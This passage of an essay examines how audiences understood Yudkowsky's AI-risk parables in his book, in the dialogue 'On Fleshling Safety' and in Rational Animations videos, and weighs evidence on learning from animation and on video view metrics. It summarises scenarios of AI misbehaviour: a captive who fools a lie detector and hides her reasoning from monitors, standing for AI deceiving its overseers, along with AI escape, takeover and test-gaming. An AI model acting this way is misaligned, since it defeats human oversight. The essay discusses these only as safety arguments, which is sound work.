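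Plenty of readers liked the parables. An AI safety researcher who admires Yudkowsky's fiction found the audiobook's performance of them hilarious, and recommended the book to general readers while rejecting its main thesis. The economist Jason Furman wrote on Goodreads that he liked the "parables and fairy tales" and that several would stick with him, but he was "not at all convinced". Another Goodreads reviewer, who has worked in AI for more than three decades, found the book hard to finish because it relied on fiction for proof. Those who worried that the parables would be lost on some readers were all talking about other people. David Wood, for example, planned to use the parables in his own conversations but wondered whether some of their strength would "fly over the heads of some readers".

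### What stating the moral changed

None of these reviewers took the birds as a defence of relativism, asked what they were a metaphor for, or proposed that humanity should step aside for a better species. Commenters on the 2008 story did all three. Most people who summarised the book's argument understood it to be that a superintelligence would have goals unlike ours, but they disagreed about whether that was likely and what would follow from it.

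The stated moral probably helped, as the hint did in the experiments with the fortress and the tumour. But readers of the book had other hints. They had bought a book about AI killing everyone, and had read four chapters before they reached the tale about the birds. Yudkowsky and Soares had also removed most of the material on moral progress, the subject the 2008 readers had argued about. If they had printed the tale at the same point in the book without an explanation, most readers might still have guessed what it was for.

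The reviews are also a different kind of evidence from the old comments. People commenting on the pebble story were discussing a single short tale, so it was natural to say they were lost. A book reviewer can skip a tale that baffled them, and most did not mention the nests. Johnson retold the story, which is the only reason we know he swapped the roles. Reviewers are also practised readers who are used to looking for an author's argument, and anyone who gave up in the first chapter is unlikely to have reviewed the book.

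Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the book's parables by giving some readers a version without them. One LessWrong reader who was already convinced of the danger couldn't imagine who the book's long story about Sable would persuade, and asked anyone with evidence that it worked to reply.

### A dialogue for people closer to the subject

Later in 2025, Yudkowsky published *On Fleshling Safety*, a dialogue of about 23,000 words for readers who already follow arguments about AI. He described it as nonfiction in the form of a fictional conversation. The speakers are Klurl and Trapaucius, two machines whose names play on those of the robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Long ago, Trapaucius seeded a planet with simple chemistry that could copy itself. When he last looked, 20,000 years ago, it had produced humans, soft creatures with bows and arrows.

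Trapaucius, a machine, is sure that the human "fleshlings" can't be dangerous and will let him adjust their goals because he created them. AI researchers call an AI that accepts this sort of correction corrigible. Klurl, another machine, answers that nothing in the fleshlings' history was strong or precise enough to produce that one attitude out of all those they might have. The machines stand for AI developers and the humans for AI. Readers can check Klurl's argument by asking whether they would let a stranger rewrite their values because he claimed to have created life on Earth.

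When the machines arrive, they kidnap a woman called Karissa, connect her to a lie detector and order her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly. She acts tense whenever she has to lie, so that the detector will learn the wrong signs, and she tries not to think in words in case the machines are reading her thoughts. To understand the parable, readers have to know that researchers test language models for deception and read the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. Readers also need some familiarity with gradient descent to follow the dialogue. This method trains a model by repeatedly making small changes to it that reduce its errors.

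When a reader asked who the dialogue was for, Yudkowsky said that some effective altruists still hadn't understood that gradient descent doesn't determine an AI's motives, because many different motives fit the same training data. This is the lesson of the red barn. He said these people reply that training gives the AI a reason to have the motives its makers want. He had little hope of persuading those who promote this reply, but "maybe the people they propagandize can be rescued."

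Someone replied that the story "under-specifies/mis-specifies your internal motivations when writing it", at least for a learner like this reader. The joke applies Yudkowsky's argument to his own dialogue. He had one message in mind, but the reader, with the text as training data, learned a different one that fit the text equally well.

Other readers drew different lessons. At the end, a device that Trapaucius had unknowingly buried on Earth destroys all life there, just before a human-built AI can become superintelligent. One reader distinguished the "apparent moral", that good behaviour in training doesn't fix an AI's real goals, from the "actual moral", which was "First to superintelligence wins; second place is ash." Another thought the ending partly proved Trapaucius right, because he had argued that the universe was generally safe, and it was safe for the machines.

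Readers who understood the intended point argued about whether Yudkowsky had justified it. One complained that Klurl was right only because Yudkowsky had taken his examples from our world, and this reader wrote another parable to show the problem. In it, Twoicus fears that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, and a friend spends thousands of words on increasingly silly reasons for thinking it won't. The generator does produce that number, but the friend's bad arguments hadn't given Twoicus any reason to expect it. Someone defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that Klurl says only that Trapaucius is too confident, and doesn't claim to know what humans will be like.

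Another reader thought the dialogue argued against the wrong view. Trapaucius believes that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. People who trust today's language models usually believe something narrower, that the models learned from human writing what it means to follow instructions and that further training then got them to do it. The reader wrote that this belief might be mistaken, but that the dialogue doesn't explain why.

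Yudkowsky hoped to change the minds of people who had picked up a short, comforting reply from someone else, but they would have to read 23,000 words first. One early commenter enjoyed the dialogue but doubted there were many people left who didn't already agree and could be convinced by something that long. Another said they had "zoned out pretty hard" once the machines were deep into debating obedience.

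## Turning the parables into video

Someone who would not finish a 23,000-word dialogue might still watch a cartoon. The YouTube channel Rational Animations has turned several of Yudkowsky's parables into short films. Its head writer, Writer, who posted the film of *That Alien Message*, co-founded the channel in February 2021. Writer's launch announcement that spring gave the aim as bringing ideas from the rationalist community and effective altruism to "a broader audience". By April 2025 the channel described itself as a team of about 40 people focused particularly on AI safety and alignment, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025).

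Writer wanted to reach this audience without sending it to LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, because a large number of newcomers could spoil the discussion there. In the announcement, Writer promised never to urge viewers to join either forum, and to stop linking to them if the channel became big. This protects the forums, but it also means many viewers will never see the essays that surrounded the parables.

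### From word for word to rewritten

The film of the pebble story, released in January 2023, uses the original text unchanged. It therefore makes the same point, that greater intelligence won't give a machine its makers' values, and viewers have to work out as much for themselves as readers do.

One LessWrong commenter liked the film but agreed with other viewers that it is "not obvious what this is a metaphor for", and wondered whether they could have worked it out without knowing the original context. The commenter suggested that this might not be a problem, because less obvious things make people think, and viewers who click on the channel's other videos may find the answer there. That could only help viewers who realise they are missing something, and someone who enjoyed the film as a comedy about silly aliens would have no reason to look for an explanation.

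The channel asked people not to spoil the story but allowed hints when viewers debated it on the chat server. This is better than silence, since most students needed only a hint to apply the fortress story to the tumour. A good hint would also leave viewers the pleasure of finding the answer, though those who never join the chat won't get one.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a fable about a king who wants to know what he can trust. Its point is that it's hard to be sure of a powerful servant whose motives you can't see. The channel changed very little in the fable. Writer (2024), in *The King and the Golem*, reports cutting only some dialogue tags, such as "he said".

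The video version of *The Parable of the Dagger* also dropped the dialogue tags, and it added a scene. In Yudkowsky's story, a jester gives a king a logic puzzle about the inscriptions on two boxes. The king gets it wrong, throws the jester in the dungeon, and presents him with two more boxes, one holding the key to the jester's chains and the other a dagger. The first inscription is "Either both inscriptions are true, or both inscriptions are false." The second is "This box contains the key."

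The jester reasons that if the first inscription is true, the second must be too. If the first is false, one inscription must be true and the other false, so the second must again be true. He opens the second box and finds the dagger. The king had written the inscriptions and then put the dagger where he liked. The parable shows that you can't learn about the world by reasoning about words unless something connects the two.

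Writer kept one dialogue tag, "cried the jester in horror", partly so that viewers would realise the film was based on something they could read. Writer also added a scene without narration at the end, because the film would otherwise be "way too sad", and thought the scene didn't change the meaning.

The film doesn't explain the jester's first puzzle, which is much harder than the king's. Writer decided not to spend more time on it because people can get the gist of the story without an explanation, and recommended watching the film once straight through, then again with pauses to think about the logic. The decision seems right for this story, because the king tells the jester exactly how the dagger came to be in the box, so viewers who couldn't follow the inscriptions still hear why the jester failed. The pebble story has no similar speech to help viewers who didn't notice the primes.

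Writer changed some passages of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for the video, released in September 2023, mainly because the original refers to other articles. Yudkowsky approved the changes. In the story, you use a machine that makes whatever you wish for more likely. You wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. The story illustrates how a wish that leaves out part of what you care about can come true in a way you would hate.

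*That Alien Message*, from September 2024, is the only substantial rewrite among the five. Arthur Frost wrote it and Yudkowsky reviewed it. Its point is that a mind much faster and smarter than its makers could learn a lot from very little evidence and escape before they noticed.

Frost made the language much friendlier. Yudkowsky's original begins with a world where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140. In Frost's version "the people are a fair bit smarter", and Einstein is out stargazing with a friend when the stars start to flicker.

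The two versions differ most after the people have worked out the physics of another universe from a handful of images. Yudkowsky stops the story there to give his moral, that even Einstein made very inefficient use of evidence. He adds that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Frost continues the story, with old people explaining to children how it was possible. They say that each bit of a message can at most halve your uncertainty, but that the people had about sixteen million bits and expected the patterns to be simple.

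Frost's explanation is easier to follow, and the figure is correct. Each image has 256 rows of 512 points, with 32 bits per point, or about 4.2 million bits, and there were four images. But when Frost replaced Yudkowsky's aside, he also removed the sentence that connected the story to superintelligence, and his narration never mentions AI. So although his script is the most accessible of the five, it gives newcomers less help than the original in understanding what the story stands for.

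### What pictures and a narrator change

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky leaves open whether the Pebblesorters are biological, synthetic or "only a dream", but an animator has to decide what they look like. Viewers may find it easier to see that the Pebblesorters stand for us if they look like people, whereas cartoon animals may make it easier to laugh at them without thinking further.

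Pictures can also show that 91 pebbles fit into seven rows of thirteen, which is hard to see in a pile that looks much like a pile of 89. If an animator drew the rows as soon as Biko built his heap, viewers would see the mistake at once and wouldn't share the Pebblesorters' confusion. Drawing the pile first, and the rows only when somebody objects "But… 13!", would let viewers feel the confusion and then see why the objection is a good one. The narration could stay the same.

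Frost planned pictures of this kind for *That Alien Message*. In his script, scientists look for patterns in the flickering stars, and someone tries wrapping the string of numbers at different lengths until it looks less noisy. Later, a jittery line becomes smooth when they read the binary differently. A viewer can see why a string of ones and zeros might be an image, which is hard to grasp from a sentence about groups of 32.

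Viewers of a parable look for meaning even in details that have none. One viewer of *That Alien Message* asked how putting humans into cryonic suspension (freezing them in the hope of reviving them later) "relate[s] or contribute[s] to the metaphor". One reply was that the story needs a society that can wait millions of years without changing much, and the freezing explains how it does so. Another was that the people want everyone to live to see the escape. On either answer, the freezing stands for nothing in AI. Someone else wanted a more precise figure than the 1.005 seconds between flickers, to work out how many fingers the aliens have. A film adds colours, faces and backgrounds to what the narrator describes, so it gives viewers many more details to wonder about.

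A narrator could show viewers that the Pebblesorters are wrong, without altering the text, by reading "Reassured by such common sense" in a slightly mocking tone. But a narrator who knows the story may think the mockery is more obvious than it is, just as the speakers in Keysar and Henly's experiment overestimated how clearly they had conveyed the meaning of ambiguous sentences.

A film also sets the pace. A reader who meets the number 1957 can stop and try dividing it, but a viewer has to pause the video before the narrator moves on. So Writer's advice to watch the Dagger twice makes sense, though people who enjoyed a video they half understood seem unlikely to rewatch it.

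Finally, a film separates a story from the posts around it. This does less harm to *The Parable of the Dagger* than to the pebble story, which came late in its series. Yudkowsky put the Dagger first in his series on the use of words, so its readers had no earlier posts in that series to rely on. At the end of the Dagger film, an on-screen message directs viewers to a website other than LessWrong where they can get the background from Yudkowsky's collected essays.

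### Learning from animation

Researchers have studied how well people learn from animation, mostly with lessons about science and computing. Computer science teachers expected animations to help students understand algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, but studies have found mixed results.

Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999), in *Evaluating animations as student aids in learning computer algorithms*, suspected that animations help by getting people to predict what will happen next. They taught 88 students from subjects other than computing a way to search a network by following one path as far as it goes, then backing up and trying another. Everyone watched a six-minute lecture and read a short text. One group then watched an animation of the search. A second group used printed diagrams to predict which point the search would visit next, and the experimenter corrected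 their mistakes immediately. A third group made predictions while watching the animation, which then showed them the answer. The fourth group had extra time with the text.

All four groups did equally well on the easy questions. They differed on the seven harder ones:

| Average score out of 7 | Made predictions | Made no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the animation | 5.73 | 5.27 |
| Saw no animation | 5.24 | 4.50 |

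Predicting from paper worked about as well as watching the animation. Students who did both had the highest average score, but their lead over those who only predicted from paper could be due to chance. Some students who had only been told to watch started making predictions aloud, which supports the idea that animation helps by getting students to predict. The group with the lowest score was also the only one that got no practice with diagrams after reading the text, so the comparison isn't perfect.

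In a second experiment, with computer science students and a harder algorithm, neither animation nor prediction made a significant difference, according to Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor (2001) in *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids*. They also report that Stasko and two other colleagues had explained an earlier disappointing result by saying that an animation shows the process as an expert understands it. To learn from it, a student has to know what each moving shape represents and already understand something about the process, and beginners lack both.

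That is a serious problem for a film of a parable. Viewers will easily recognise a drawn heap of pebbles, but they also have to understand that the heap represents a moral judgement, which the drawing can't show. The most encouraging results that Kehoe and colleagues describe come from work by Richard Mayer and Richard Anderson, in which students who watched an animation of a bicycle pump or a brake while listening to an explanation did better on problems that called for creative thinking. An animator can draw a pump or a brake as it looks, but an AI's goal has no visible form.

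Kehoe and colleagues then tried a setting more like homework. Twelve graduate students could see the questions from the start and use their learning materials for as long as they liked. Those who also had animations, which they could step through forwards or backwards, averaged 20.5 correct answers out of 23, compared with 16 for the others. With so few students, the size of the difference is uncertain. But if the result holds up, a parable would teach more in a classroom, with the text and some questions available, than as one of many videos on someone's phone.

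What people learn by watching the steps can also fade. Byrne and colleagues describe a study in which people learned to do tasks on a computer. Those who saw animated demonstrations did better at first, but a week later they did worse than those who hadn't. The people who saw the demonstrations may have copied the steps without thinking much about them.

If prediction matters, the film of the pebble story could pause when the Pebblesorters discuss Biko's machine and ask viewers whether the machine will rewrite its goal. It could then show the machine counting the heaps of 91 it expects under each goal. Students in the experiment found out immediately whether they had guessed right, but viewers of a word-for-word film of the pebble story never would. Adding questions might not help, though. Byrne and colleagues mention a doctoral study in which students who answered interactive questions about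 an animation did no better than students who just watched, and if anything slightly worse.

### What the view counts measure

Rational Animations had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views on 17 August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, up from 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views in April 2025. Its audience is larger than the group of people who comment on LessWrong. But 5.5 million of the 34.2 million views (16%) are for a clip of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, that Writer uploaded years before the channel began making animated films.

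The most detailed attempt to judge whether such channels are worth their cost is by Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by three scores, then divided by what the channel had cost:

value per dollar = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

The audience score is 1 for a random person from anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. The fidelity score measures how well the message gets across, and the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, scores 1. The last score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much you agree with the message.

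Rational Animations came eighth in the comparison. It had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. A commenter who redid the ranking by views alone estimated that the channel got about five views per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average when a channel, such as Rational Animations, didn't supply its own data. They based this figure on conversations with video makers, but the true share varies a lot. One creator reported about 40% for a good 12-minute video and 12% for his most popular podcasts. The study estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos, but he replied that the real total was 46.4 million. If the rest of that estimate was right, his viewers watched about 48% of each video on average.

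Even an exact watch-time figure would be weak evidence that viewers understood the pebble story. Someone who watches the whole video and wrongly concludes that morality is relative adds more minutes than someone who gets the point halfway through and stops.

The fidelity score is supposed to deal with this, but Abramovitch set it after watching many of the videos and talking to others, including Chen. Nobody asked a newcomer what a video had been about. Someone who already knows the arguments is judging how well they come across to people who don't, and the curse of knowledge distorts that kind of judgment most.

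The audience score also works against newcomers. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a 12 and Rational Animations' viewers a 4, partly because of an informal survey. He asked about 50 people, mostly at gathering places in San Francisco, about AI safety YouTubers, and nearly all of them named Miles first. A few said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is a sensible way to score videos meant to recruit researchers, but a channel that wants a broader audience will do badly on it even if it explains AI well.

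Martin Percy, a director of interactive films, objected to calling any of this effectiveness. He thought a more accurate title for the study would have been "What is the cost per view of AI Safety YouTubers?" He argued that YouTube is an advertising medium and advertisers only need to know that people saw their advert, so it records exposure but has no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds.

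Percy recommends videos that stop and ask viewers questions, and he gives two examples of his own. At the start of a workshop on AI, about 10% of participants compared the importance of AI to that of human evolution, and about 40% did so at the end. He counts this as learning, but it is a change of opinion, and people could change their opinion without being able to explain anything about AI. His other example is stronger because it tested whether people could do what they had been taught. People who learned CPR from his interactive film did 29% better when tested six months later than people who had learned face to face. The equivalent test for the pebble story would be a question about a new machine with a different bad goal.

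*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the cost study, argues for measuring what viewers do, not how long they watch, if the aim is to get people to take action. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about such risks, commented that his group surveys people before and after they see its media work. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and the change lasted. This measures persuasion much more directly than a view count does, but it would count a viewer who now fears evil robots and one who understood Biko's machine as equal successes.

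The channel could more easily check whether puzzled viewers of the pebble film go on to other videos, as hoped. It could count how many of them watched one of its explainers next, and compare that with the number for a film that states its point. It would still have to ask some of them whether they had found the answer.

### Stories with the argument attached

*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has reached far more people than a typical Rational Animations film. It was the first full video from AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The presenter, Aric Floyd, takes viewers through a detailed scenario called AI 2027. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours announced that the video had passed 10 million views, more than a quarter of the total for all Rational Animations videos. It cost about $126,000 including staff time, or a little over a cent a view.

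The film also tells a story, but it is about AI companies and AI systems, so viewers don't need to work out what the characters stand for. That may be part of its appeal, but the presenter, the subject or the timing may be too. Its 10 million views don't show that people understood it any better than they understood the pebble story.

The makers felt that their first two videos had been "circling around the central message", so in their next one they set out to go through a whole argument for worrying about losing control of AI. They adapted the story of Sable from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explained the reasoning behind it, and interviewed Nate Soares along with people who hold a range of views on the book. They also told viewers where they disagreed with the book, whereas viewers of the pebble film have to think of objections themselves.

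Stating the argument didn't make everything clear. One viewer couldn't tell how Sable had held back its competitors, why the virus it released stopped at 10%, or why it acted as it did in the section on extinction. Another found the film compelling but possibly too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the makers had tested it on one.

Rational Animations has moved in the same direction. In 2023 and 2024 it was already making explainers between the parables, on subjects such as how researchers look inside AI systems. Writer announced three parable films between September 2023 and November 2024. In the first seven months of 2025, Rational Animations released six new videos, none of them parables. One was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its makers wanted. This is the lesson of the red barn. Another was about how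 people could check the work of AIs smarter than they are, and a third went step by step through one way AI could cause human extinction.

The two recent hits that OutlierKit lists in August 2026 are also explainers. Of the 48 channel videos in OutlierKit's sample, 16 are about AI safety and 7 are parables, according to an automated count.

Writer doesn't seem to have said why the parables stopped. An earlier comment about how the channel picks its subjects comes closest to a reason. Writer had been using a spreadsheet of guesses about each idea's impact, popularity and how easy it would be to adapt. The team then listed AI safety topics to prioritise, "especially because sometimes they build on each other." Explainers suit this plan because each can prepare viewers for the next. Yudkowsky wrote each of his parables for a different place in his own series, so they don't form a course when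 filmed one at a time. Money may also have mattered. One of the 2025 videos was a collaboration with ControlAI, which explained the danger directly in its briefings to lawmakers.

The channel still tells odd stories. One of its two recent hits, *What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI*, has 456,000 views. It is about Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people asking the questions, and it uses him as a warning that an AI can pass a test in the same way. A horse that does sums is as strange a starting point as a heap of pebbles, but Clever Hans was real, and viewers can tell from the title that his story is relevant to AI.
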